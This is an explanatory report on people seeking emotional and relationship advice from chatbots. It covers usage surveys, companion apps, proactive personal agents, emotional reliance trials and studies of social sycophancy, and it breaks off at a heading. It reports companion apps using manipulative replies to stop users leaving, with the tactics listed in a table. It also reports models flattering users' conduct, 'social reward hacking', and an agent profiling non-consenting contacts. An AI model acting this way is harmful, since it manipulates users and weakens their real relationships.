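# Emotional and relationship advice from general-purpose chatbots, and safeguards for minors

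## What people bring to general-purpose chatbots

A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot that a company offers for any task. The best-known examples are ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Meta AI. People use them to look things up, write, plan and code, and many also talk to them about their own lives. The makers of companion products such as Replika and Character.AI design and sell them as a friend, a partner or a character with whom the user has a continuing relationship. The two kinds of product differ in design and marketing, but some people treat ChatGPT as a friend too.

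Affective use means conversations that a person has with a chatbot for emotional or psychological reasons, including advice, coaching, counselling and company. Personal guidance means requests about what the user should do in their own life. The two overlap when a man asks whether he should text the girlfriend who just left him, or a daughter asks how to answer a father who has not spoken to her since she moved out. A widower who writes that the house is very quiet wants company and has no decision to make. A student who writes that everyone would be better off without her is in a crisis, and she may not have asked for anything.

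Users often don't plan to seek emotional support when they open the app. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes how such support tends to grow out of ordinary tasks. For example, someone who wants help with a resignation letter might mention why she is resigning, and twenty minutes later be describing how her manager humiliated her. Providers therefore cannot limit safeguards to a menu option for emotional support, because many of these users will never select it.

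### How an assistant comes to sound caring

Chatbots learn to write sympathetic replies during training, rather than choosing from replies written in advance. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of human text, including letters, novels, advice columns and forum threads where strangers console one another. From this text the model learns how people usually reply when somebody writes that their mother has died. People then rate or compare the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Raters tend to prefer replies that are patient and warm, and replies that agree with them. This second stage therefore produces much of the kindness, but it also pushes the model towards sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

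Developers then write down how the model should behave and train it to follow those rules. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. According to Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), the company trains Claude to be clear that it is an AI assistant and to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay. Finally, the company that runs the app places a standing instruction ahead of every conversation, and may also offer a choice of personalities, a voice, or a memory of earlier chats. The same model can sound brisk in one app and tender in another, and a company can change the tone for all its users at once by editing the standing instruction.

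### What Anthropic counted in 2025

Anthropic's study was one of the first large measurements of affective use, though research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already found low rates on ChatGPT. Anthropic randomly sampled about 4.5 million conversations from free and paid Claude.ai accounts over thirteen days in April 2025. It used Clio, a tool that has a model label and group conversations so that researchers can see patterns without reading individual chats. The researchers first removed requests for content such as stories and blog posts, then kept conversations the model classed as interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or roleplay. That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the total. Most were advice and coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%.

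The 2.9% figure depends on how accurately the model classified conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that human raters and the model agreed on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time in a check of 100 conversations, which is decent agreement for categories with blurry boundaries. But because the category is rare, even a low error rate could change the figure substantially. If the model wrongly tagged one in a hundred ordinary conversations, those errors would account for almost one percentage point of the 2.9%. The model could just as easily have missed conversations that belonged in the category. The categories also deliberately exclude some conversations. About 14% of those that a separate check marked as emotionally significant fell outside all the categories, often because the user wanted medical information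 or the meaning of a dream.

Anthropic also measured how often Claude pushed back, meaning that it refused or challenged something the user asked for or said. Claude did so in fewer than 10% of coaching, counselling, companionship and advice conversations, typically when users asked for dangerous weight-loss advice, said they intended to harm themselves, or asked for a diagnosis. The rate could be low because users seldom asked for anything objectionable or because Claude let too much pass. Anthropic itself raised the concern that people might get used to an "endless empathy" that no friend can supply.

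To measure changes in mood, Anthropic compared the tone of users' first three and last three messages in conversations with at least six user messages. On a scale from very negative to very positive, tone improved slightly on average, though the largest group of conversations showed no change. People often use flatter language after first describing a problem, which would produce some improvement regardless of the replies. Anthropic also instructed the classifier to score expressed tone and disregard the subject, so a user who wrote of feeling peace at the thought of death would count as positive. The measure has some value for detecting conversations that descend into open despair, but it cannot detect a person whose calm is itself the warning sign. Anthropic did not follow users over time and drew no conclusion about their lives after the conversations.

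In the study's longer conversations, counselling or coaching occasionally turned into companionship, although the user had come for something else. The study gives no percentage for this shift, but it may matter more to a designer than the findings that have one. Conversations also drifted from tasks into feelings, so the category a conversation starts in is a poor guide to the category it will be in an hour later.

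### Why the usage figures seem to conflict

Surveys give far larger numbers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems, found that 33% of a representative sample of 2,028 people in the UK had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction within the past year. 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. In the United States, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University put the share at 27% of adults who use the internet, based on interviews in May 2026.

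A third of the population and 3% of conversations can both be right, because they are shares of different totals. In an invented town of 1,000 adults, 600 use an assistant at least once in a year. In any given week, 400 use it and have ten conversations each, or 4,000 in total. In one week, 80 of them talk to it about something painful, in 116 conversations, which is about 3% of that week's total. Some of the 80 come back every week, while others have only one bad week, and different people have bad weeks at different times. By the end of the year, 330 people, about a third of the town's adults, have had at least one such conversation.

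| Count | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 116 affective conversations in the week | 4,000 conversations in the week | 2.9% |
| 80 people who had them | 400 users in the week | 20% |
| 80 people who had them | 1,000 adults | 8% |
| 330 people with at least one in the year | 600 users in the year | 55% |
| 330 people with at least one in the year | 1,000 adults | 33% |

A single set of habits can produce Anthropic's 2.9% and the UK Institute's 8% and 33%. The real figures come from different countries and products, so the match shows only that they need not contradict each other.

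The share of conversations has two other limitations. It gives a four-hour exchange in the middle of the night the same weight as a request for a recipe. It also changes when people's emotional needs don't. If the townspeople started using the chatbot for coding and doubled their conversations to 8,000, the affective share would drop to 1.45%, even though the same 80 people still had the same troubles. The share of users is therefore a better basis for deciding how much care the emotional cases deserve, while the share of conversations is useful for estimating how often a safeguard will have to run. Providers report some figures by week. For example, OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is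 a large population on a platform of that size.

Surveys also use different denominators. Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 31% of regular users used the systems for personal and emotional support, which is close to the UK Institute's 33% but has a different denominator. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who already use generative AI used it for this purpose, as did almost half of those in severe psychological distress. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. Only about half of the adults used chatbots at all, so this is roughly one in five users.

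Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems*, 6% of US adults surveyed in spring 2026 said they had used AI for "therapy", 25% had used it for advice on a personal matter, and 14% had talked to it for companionship. The 27% figure in Elon University's *Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions* is broader because it also includes entertainment. The Center calls these respondents "AI companion users", a confusing label because the systems it names are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classified roughly 6% of conversations as personal guidance, a category that includes questions about whether to take a job. That is about double the share Anthropic had earlier classified as affective.

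Estimates still differ somewhat after all these corrections. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries and classed 59% of its UK participants as users for emotional support, against about 20% in France, Germany and the Netherlands. Its question covered managing stress and personal reflection, and it recruited through a commercial panel with quotas. The two UK estimates, 59% and 33%, are too far apart to average, and the one from the representative sample is more reliable on how common the practice is. Age differences are less in doubt. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* gives 20% for adults under 30 and 2% for those aged 65 and over. Use also starts before adulthood, which is why RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) began its sample at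 age 12.

### Advice more than company

Surveys disagree on how many people use chatbots for emotional support, but they largely agree on what people want, with advice ahead of company in nearly all of them. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among the users Amat-Lefort and colleagues surveyed, 49.4% turned to chatbots to manage stress and anxiety, 44.9% were curious, 41.3% wanted to process emotions, 30.2% wanted help with a relationship and 17.6% wanted relief from loneliness. The group also collected 731 real prompts, which were mainly about loneliness, stress, relationship conflicts and mental health struggles.

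The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked 1,000 people who use AI for social and emotional purposes about their habits. Just over half (53%) agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people, and 38% agreed that they sometimes chat with it just to feel less alone. Most (59%) would rather talk with friends or family. Still, 31% called the chatbot a friend, 11% preferred it to friends and family, and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. A provider that designs only for people seeking advice will serve the larger group but overlook the users with the most at stake.

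### Why they choose a chatbot

Users in the seven-country survey rated the benefits on a five-point scale, giving 4.26 to round-the-clock availability, 4.12 to cost and 4.10 to being able to express feelings without fear of judgement. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), which covers health information in general, found that most people wanted quick advice. Trouble affording or reaching care also played a part, particularly for younger adults.

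Those answers suggest someone who would see a therapist if one were affordable and available at any hour, but Varadarajan and colleagues found that fear of being a burden was a more common reason for turning to AI. They surveyed 202 US adults who had used AI for emotional support and who had, within the past year, had suicidal thoughts, self-harmed, received emergency or inpatient psychiatric care, or had symptoms of or treatment for a diagnosed condition. Asked why they had turned to AI, 62.4% said they did not want to burden or worry another person. Fewer said they had nobody they trusted to talk to (40.1%), that professional help cost too much (30.7%), or that it was not available soon enough (29.2%). Most had some access to care, since 71.3% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication, or both.

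One of the two surveys asked what is good about a chatbot, and the other asked why people had gone to a chatbot instead of a person. The second question addresses the choice more directly, but its 202 respondents were recruited online and all had recent mental health concerns, so they cannot represent everyone who asks ChatGPT about a breakup. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) found similar reasons in Reddit discussions, mainly constant availability, anonymity, lack of judgement and not burdening another person. If the wish to avoid burdening others explains chatbot use more widely, cheaper therapy would draw away fewer of these users than expected, and a reply that simply tells them to open up to a friend would recommend the very thing they were avoiding.

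People also want privacy from those who could judge them or act on what they hear. In the Elon survey, 39% said they occasionally tell AI things they would not tell other people. In the study by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One of them, a woman who cares for a husband with Alzheimer's, had nobody to look after him if a hospital admitted her. The public does not expect much privacy from the companies that run chatbots. About seven in ten US adults told Gottfried and colleagues that AI will make their personal information less secure.

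Some groups use the system without trusting it. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) modelled what leads to frequent use among 1,343 users in the same seven countries. Trust in the system predicted use among educated and higher-income people, but not among older adults and people of lower socioeconomic status, for whom the practical benefits predicted use by themselves. A provider therefore cannot take frequent use as evidence that people feel safe with the product, especially among users with the fewest alternatives.

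## Deciding what the assistant may start, remember and prolong

A student asks a chatbot whether she should apologise to her flatmate, reads the answer and closes the app. If the app messages her the next morning to ask how the apology went, she is using a different kind of product, even if the advice was identical. Two scales help describe the difference. Proactivity is how much the system starts contact or raises personal matters unprompted. Persistence is how much memory, a stable personality and long conversations help a relationship continue from one session to the next.

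Proactivity covers unprompted messages, phone notifications, emotional check-ins and closing offers, which end a reply by inviting another turn. Ordinary ChatGPT showed little proactivity when Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, and they had to instruct volunteers to start a conversation every day. Several companion apps are much more proactive. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that popular ones often try to keep users from leaving after they say goodbye.

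Persistence covers saved memory, a fixed persona, session length and attachment to one version of a model. Replika is at the high end because it gives each user a single companion. De Freitas and colleagues had to create a new Replika profile for every test conversation to avoid carry-over from the last one. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, they picked another character from the screen. One-off chats like these have about the least persistence possible.

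Companion products usually rank higher than assistants on both scales, but a product's label is a poor guide to its behaviour. Flourish, a companion app sold as a "24/7 Wellness Buddy", did not try to talk any of the researchers' 200 simulated users out of leaving.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues searched real chatbot conversations for 60 farewell expressions and found at least one in 23.2% of chats on Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of chats on Flourish. Among the most engaged conversations, the share was more than half. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to say goodbye, which gives the app a convenient moment to try to stop them from leaving.

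The researchers then audited six companion apps. They had GPT-4o write the user's side of a short chat, sent a goodbye after four exchanges and collected 200 replies per app. Two coders judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation to keep the user talking. The share that did was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai. The average is 37.4% for those five apps and 31% when the sixth, Flourish, is included. Four exchanges are too few for a relationship to form, so the apps were behaving this way by default. On Character.ai, though, users write many of the characters, so some of the clinginess may come from those users.

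To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a GPT-4 chatbot, and then send a goodbye. Each participant received one of six randomly assigned replies.

| Jessie's answer to the goodbye | Messages the user then sent (mean) | Seconds the user then stayed (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
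| Roleplayed grabbing of the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Plea not to leave | 0.93 | 42 |

Every manipulative answer kept people in the conversation longer than the plain farewell did, and the politest one worked best. Enjoyment did not explain this. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while anger led to short bursts of extra messages. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back, and in 75.4% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many replied out of politeness, and one reassured Jessie that it had been "more than enough". In a later experiment, the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, and needy and coercive wording had the strongest effect.

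De Freitas and colleagues deliberately excluded general-purpose assistants, so the 37% does not apply to ChatGPT or Claude. The experiment is still relevant to them because the most effective line appealed to curiosity and contained no endearment. An assistant that ended its breakup advice by mentioning "one sign he'll come back that most people miss" would be making the same appeal in a tone that suits a productivity tool.

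### Assistants are moving up both scales

By the time of that research, ChatGPT already had saved memory, a voice mode and custom instructions, in which users describe themselves and how they want it to respond. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* (2025) also discussed ChatGPT Pulse, a feature OpenAI was then preparing, which delivers personalised updates based on a user's chats, feedback and connected apps. A feature like this can contact users because of something they typed the day before.

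The personal agents of 2026 go further. These assistants carry out tasks in the user's own accounts and keep working between conversations. Meta launched Muse on September 8, and *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that it "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing dots* described Dots as "always-on agents". Dots reached subscribers on the $20 plan on December 2, according to *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026).

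An assistant's ability to act without a prompt matters more in a family quarrel than in managing a calendar. If a chatbot drafts a furious email to an ex-husband, he will see it only if the user sends it. Muse can send email itself, and once a user has shared a goal, it advances the work on its own, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). OpenAI lists review and approval of actions among the controls on Dots. A provider would be wise to require approval for messages to relatives and partners, whatever the user's general settings.

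The makers mostly describe the agents as help with errands and work. OpenAI's examples, in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, are meetings, travel arrangements and debugging. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in an essay quoted by ABC News that everyone's agent will work around the clock to improve their relationships and health as well as their finances. Meta restricts Muse to people aged 18 and over. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) says that the company did not design ChatGPT to replace or mimic human relationships, but that people may choose to use it that way.

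*Meta's Muse AI Is Winning Over Older Adults. Privacy Experts Are Worried* (Chow, 2026) reports that older Americans use Muse for companionship as well as everyday tasks. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) describes naming his agent Puck and, within days, using it more and more. In November, Muse began speaking in a voice that the user selects, according to *Meta makes Muse agents speak* (Hutchinson, 2026). TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* notes that Muse looks more like a customisable toy than an adult's productivity tool, and that a keychain version, Muse Charm, is on the way. Child-safety campaigners told TechRadar that both pose severe risks to children and teenagers. How well an adults-only rule protects children depends on how well the age check works.

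These products also remember information about people who never agreed to it. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) draws on internal instructions under which Muse maps users and their contacts, including contacts who don't use Muse. If a user complains to Muse about her boyfriend every week, his entry could consist largely of her complaints, and he would have no way to correct it.

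### Attachment to one version of a model

Users can also become attached to the way a particular model writes. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, a model that many people valued for its warmth. Users found the new model's tone muted, even emotionless, and protested. OpenAI partly restored the old model within 24 hours, according to NYU Stern. By then, online communities such as the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendisAI had formed around creating digital partners. Replika's users had reacted similarly, with something like grief, when that app removed erotic roleplay.

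Correcting a model can be awkward. OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that the model's personality had become too sycophantic, but users protested when it later replaced the model with a less effusive one. The protests do not show how many people were attached to the old model, since a small group can be loud and some protesters may just have preferred it for work. Giving notice and keeping both models available for a while would make the next change easier. A provider should also check that the outgoing model does not describe its retirement to users as a death.

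### What the OpenAI and MIT studies found

Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot that displaces people, obligations or the user's wellbeing. A man who cancels on his friends to keep talking to Claude may be emotionally reliant, but enjoying the conversations does not make him so if he still sees his friends. The largest early attempt to measure something close to this was a pair of studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, one of ordinary ChatGPT use and the other a controlled trial.

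*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check more than 3 million conversations for signs such as seeking support, expressing affection or using pet names. The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, the spoken version of ChatGPT, and compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. Most of the roughly 6,000 power users showed any given sign rarely or never. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations, and averages for the whole platform would hide this group.

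The researchers also followed power users over time. Among those with at least 14 days of use, emotional signs stayed level or declined for most and rose steadily for a minority. The researchers could not tell from the data whether the chatbot or something in those users' lives caused the increase.

The accompanying survey drew 4,076 replies, 2,333 from the random sample and 1,743 from power users. The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group did so. They also reported slightly more distress at changes in its voice or personality, nine months before the GPT-4o protests. The survey may have missed some of the most attached users, because it was voluntary and appeared only on the website, although voice mode had started on phones.

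Fang and colleagues recruited 2,539 adults for the trial, and 981 completed it. Each used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence (distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it) and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences).

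| Comparison | Result | Did the researchers randomise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Voice against text | More time per day: 5.56 minutes (neutral) and 6.16 (engaging) against 4.35 | Yes |
| Voice against text, at equal usage time | Less loneliness, dependence and problematic use | Yes, but with an adjustment |
| Personal topics against free choice, at equal usage time | More loneliness, less dependence and problematic use | Yes, but with an adjustment |
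| Longer against shorter daily use | More loneliness, dependence and problematic use, less time with people | No |
| Everyone, start against end | Less lonely, less time with people | No, and there was no chatbot-free group |

The clearest causal result is that voice, especially an expressive voice, makes people use the chatbot for longer. The comparisons at equal usage time are weaker evidence, because the assigned mode changed how long people talked. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was unusually keen for that group, while six minutes was ordinary for someone with the engaging voice. Matching people on minutes therefore compares different sorts of people, which randomisation was meant to prevent. The effects were also small, with coefficients for voice against text between 0.03 and 0.11 on scales spanning three or four points.

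Heavy use correlates with worse outcomes, but this doesn't show that it causes them. Phang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.217 between usage time and change in socialising, so usage time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. People who socialised less at the start also used the chatbot slightly more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting point, but events during the month could still have affected both usage and outcomes. For example, someone whose girlfriend leaves him in week two may well go out less and use the chatbot more, without either change causing the other.

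"Heavy" use is also relative in this trial. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.32 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 27.65, so the trial provides little evidence about a person who talks to it for four hours a night. It included no one under 18. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the drop in loneliness across the whole group could reflect holidays or the season.

Findings over a shorter period are more encouraging. De Freitas and colleagues draw on an earlier study in which 314 people talked to a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, and report that such conversations can ease loneliness because people feel heard. Chatbots could bring relief after a week and also lead to reliance after a year, and a 28-day trial falls awkwardly between those two periods.

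Both the person and the product seem to contribute to emotional use and dependence. In the MIT trial, people who began lonelier showed more emotional signs in their conversations. Those who had used companion chatbots before, trusted ChatGPT more or saw it as a friend ended the month more dependent on it. These findings were exploratory, and dependence may have led to the trust or friendship. Phang and colleagues also warn of "social reward hacking", in which a model uses emotional cues to win approval or shape what users want, at the expense of their longer-term wellbeing. They add that it is hard to distinguish a model that pushes someone into emotional use from one that enables what the person already wanted. A provider can stop its model from pushing users toward emotional use without first resolving that question.

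### Memory, check-ins, endings and breaks

Memory helps most when a user returns to a painful subject. A woman who told ChatGPT in March about a miscarriage should not have to explain in June why a friend's baby shower upsets her, and a user who once wrote about wanting to die needs later replies that take account of it. But the chatbot can also bring up the miscarriage while she is planning a dinner, or on a tablet she shares with her husband. Phang and colleagues leave open whether memory mainly helps a model to support people or to exploit them. Their trial kept memory on for both text and voice, so it could not isolate memory's effect. A cautious default is to ask before saving a sensitive disclosure, show it in a list the user can edit, and use it only when the user returns to the subject. Signs of danger are the hardest to handle, since a user may delete the entry that would make a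 later message alarming.

The case for check-ins is stronger than their reputation suggests. Many of the distressed users whom Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed had turned to AI because they did not want to burden anyone, and people like that may not ask for help a second time. With a message the next day, they don't have to. But it also means the chatbot always initiates contact, gives the company a caring-sounding reason to send notifications, and can put "How are you feeling after last night?" on a lock screen where a parent or violent partner can see it. If the user does not answer, the provider may have no means of following up on the concern it expressed. Neither the platform analysis nor the trial tested check-ins. Until somebody does, they are defensible only if the user requests them for a stated time and purpose, the notification is neutrally worded, and there is an end date.

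The wording of a closing offer matters more than whether the assistant makes one. "I can help you draft the text to your sister" names a task, so the user can judge whether she wants it. A hint that the assistant has held something back appeals to curiosity, which in the Jessie experiment kept people writing after they had decided to go. If every reply ends with an offer, even a useful one, the user never reaches a natural end. A simple rule would allow a concrete offer when it serves the original request, and none after a goodbye. The exception is when someone who has been talking about suicide says goodbye, because this may be a warning, and the assistant should not just reply with a polite goodbye.

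A break reminder is a message that suggests stopping after a long stretch of use. Reminders are appealing because usage time was the strongest predictor of emotional engagement that Phang and colleagues found. But their research did not randomly assign anyone to shorter use, so it cannot show that using a chatbot less would make people less lonely. On an average day, even the heaviest user in the trial would not have seen a reminder set at one hour. A timer also cannot distinguish a compulsive session from a frightened person's only conversation that week, and that person may feel dismissed by the interruption. Total use over several days, together with signs that the user is neglecting sleep, work or friends, would be a better trigger than the length of one session. In a crisis, the chatbot should offer help instead of a reminder.

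A user may tell the assistant that she loves it. The instructions for one of OpenAI's classifiers include an invented exchange in which a user calls ChatGPT their best friend and it replies "Neat!" That reply is tactless, but declaring love in return would be worse, since it invites her to organise her life around a feeling that the provider cannot vouch for. Coldness has not been shown to help either. In the MIT trial, the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral one, and among heavier users the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text. The assistant can be warm about what the conversations have meant to her, plain about being an AI, and interested in who else she talks to. It should not tell her that it misses her when she is away, because that gives her a reason to feel guilty about going out.

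## Advising on a relationship from one side of the story

A woman tells a chatbot that her boyfriend ignored her all evening at her sister's wedding and then accused her of flirting. The chatbot has nothing to check her account against. A friend who hears the same story has probably met the boyfriend, and may know that the couple have had this quarrel before. A counsellor who sees only one partner also hears only one side, but can spend several sessions learning more.

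Training on people's ratings favours agreement, which makes it harder for a chatbot to allow for the side of the story it hasn't heard. A woman asking about her boyfriend can give a thumbs-up to a reply that takes her side, but he doesn't get to rate it.

If a model agrees with a user that Nice is the capital of France, anyone can look up the answer and see that it is wrong, but nobody can look up whether the user was right to storm out of a wedding. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use the term social sycophancy for this harder case, in which a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image without good grounds. A model can flatter a user this way even while contradicting them, as when the user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you".

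### How often models approved of the user

Cheng and colleagues measured social sycophancy with the action endorsement rate. They divided the number of replies that explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do by the number that explicitly approved or disapproved. If 30 of a model's 100 replies approve, 20 disapprove and 50 take no clear position, its rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the replies and left out the unclear ones because human annotators could not reliably tell implied approval from neutrality.

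They applied the measure to eleven models and three sets of text.

| Text given to the models | Human approval rate | Average model approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 open-ended questions asking for personal advice | 39% | 48 points higher |
| 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole in which the crowd blamed the writer | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements describing a potentially harmful act, such as forging a signature | No human comparison | 47% |

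The paper describes the first gap as "48% higher", but its chart plots differences from the 39% baseline, so the gap is most likely 48 percentage points. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to the advice questions and 1,432 of the 6,560 replies to the statements about harmful acts were explicit enough to count toward the rates. Cheng and colleagues tried other ways of treating the unclear replies and found the same pattern each time.

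An October 2025 preprint with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), lists the models. The four proprietary ones were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The other seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The team tested them between March and August 2025, so the rates describe models of that generation.

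For the Reddit posts, the researchers instructed each model to output only "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole), so a model could not say that the writer was right to be upset but wrong to shout. The crowd had blamed every one of these writers, and random verdicts would also have cleared about half of them. The 51% alone therefore shows only that the models' verdicts often differed from the crowd's. The evidence that the models favor the user comes mostly from the open-ended advice questions, where human advisers could also approve but did so far less often.

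### Whether a Reddit verdict is a fair standard

The Decoder describes a case from the study in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The top-voted human reply pointed out that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said the writer was not at fault and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

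Quarrels between partners are seldom as clear as the rubbish case, where few people would side with GPT-4o. Commenters on r/AmITheAsshole are self-selected, and the dataset takes the top comment as the verdict. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their human baselines reflect American norms. Commenters in another country might give a different verdict on, for example, a grown son who refuses to lend his parents money.

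Reddit readers share the chatbot's main handicap of having only the writer's account, but they still noticed what the writer had excused or skipped over. Cheng and colleagues' finding also held up when they replaced the Reddit verdicts with judgements by paid online workers. The Reddit verdicts are good enough to show which way the models lean, but they would make a poor training target, since someone asking for help with a quarrel usually needs to know what to do next more than whose fault it was.

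### What approval does to the person who asked

The preprint reported two experiments on people, and the published version adds a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts that other users had condemned, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table shows how much approval changed participants' ratings on seven-point scales, compared with disapproval.

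| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants showed willingness to repair by agreeing that they should apologise, do something to make things better or change their own behaviour. When they wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Participants still rated the approving replies as better and trusted their source more. In the live chat, they were 13% more inclined to use the approving model again.

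A machine-like tone did not weaken the effect on people's judgement, and neither did telling them that the reply came from an AI, although they trusted the AI less. Approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss that person's point of view, so designing replies to include the other person's side would be more useful than changing the tone.

The experiments lacked a neutral comparison group, because people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. In the live study, according to the preprint, the researchers compared the flattering chatbot with one they had instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the measured difference may therefore be due to the disapproval rather than the flattery.

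Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, which set out several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment with 1,099 people, users who had a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral one did, and they were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues asked users how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. But the experiment's results suggest that one flattering conversation does less harm, compared with a neutral one, than the figures in the table imply.

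Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The chatbot users discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, the sycophantic group was nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. This group rated its satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. That difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people.

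They attribute this to users comparing the people in their lives unfavorably with the chatbot. Participants who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points for those who used the sycophantic one. In a shorter experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. If the woman from the wedding feels that way, she may never call her sister, who was also there.

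When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, usually because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. A company that lets users pick a personality, or chooses one based on thumbs-up ratings, should expect the same result.

### What Anthropic found in its own conversations

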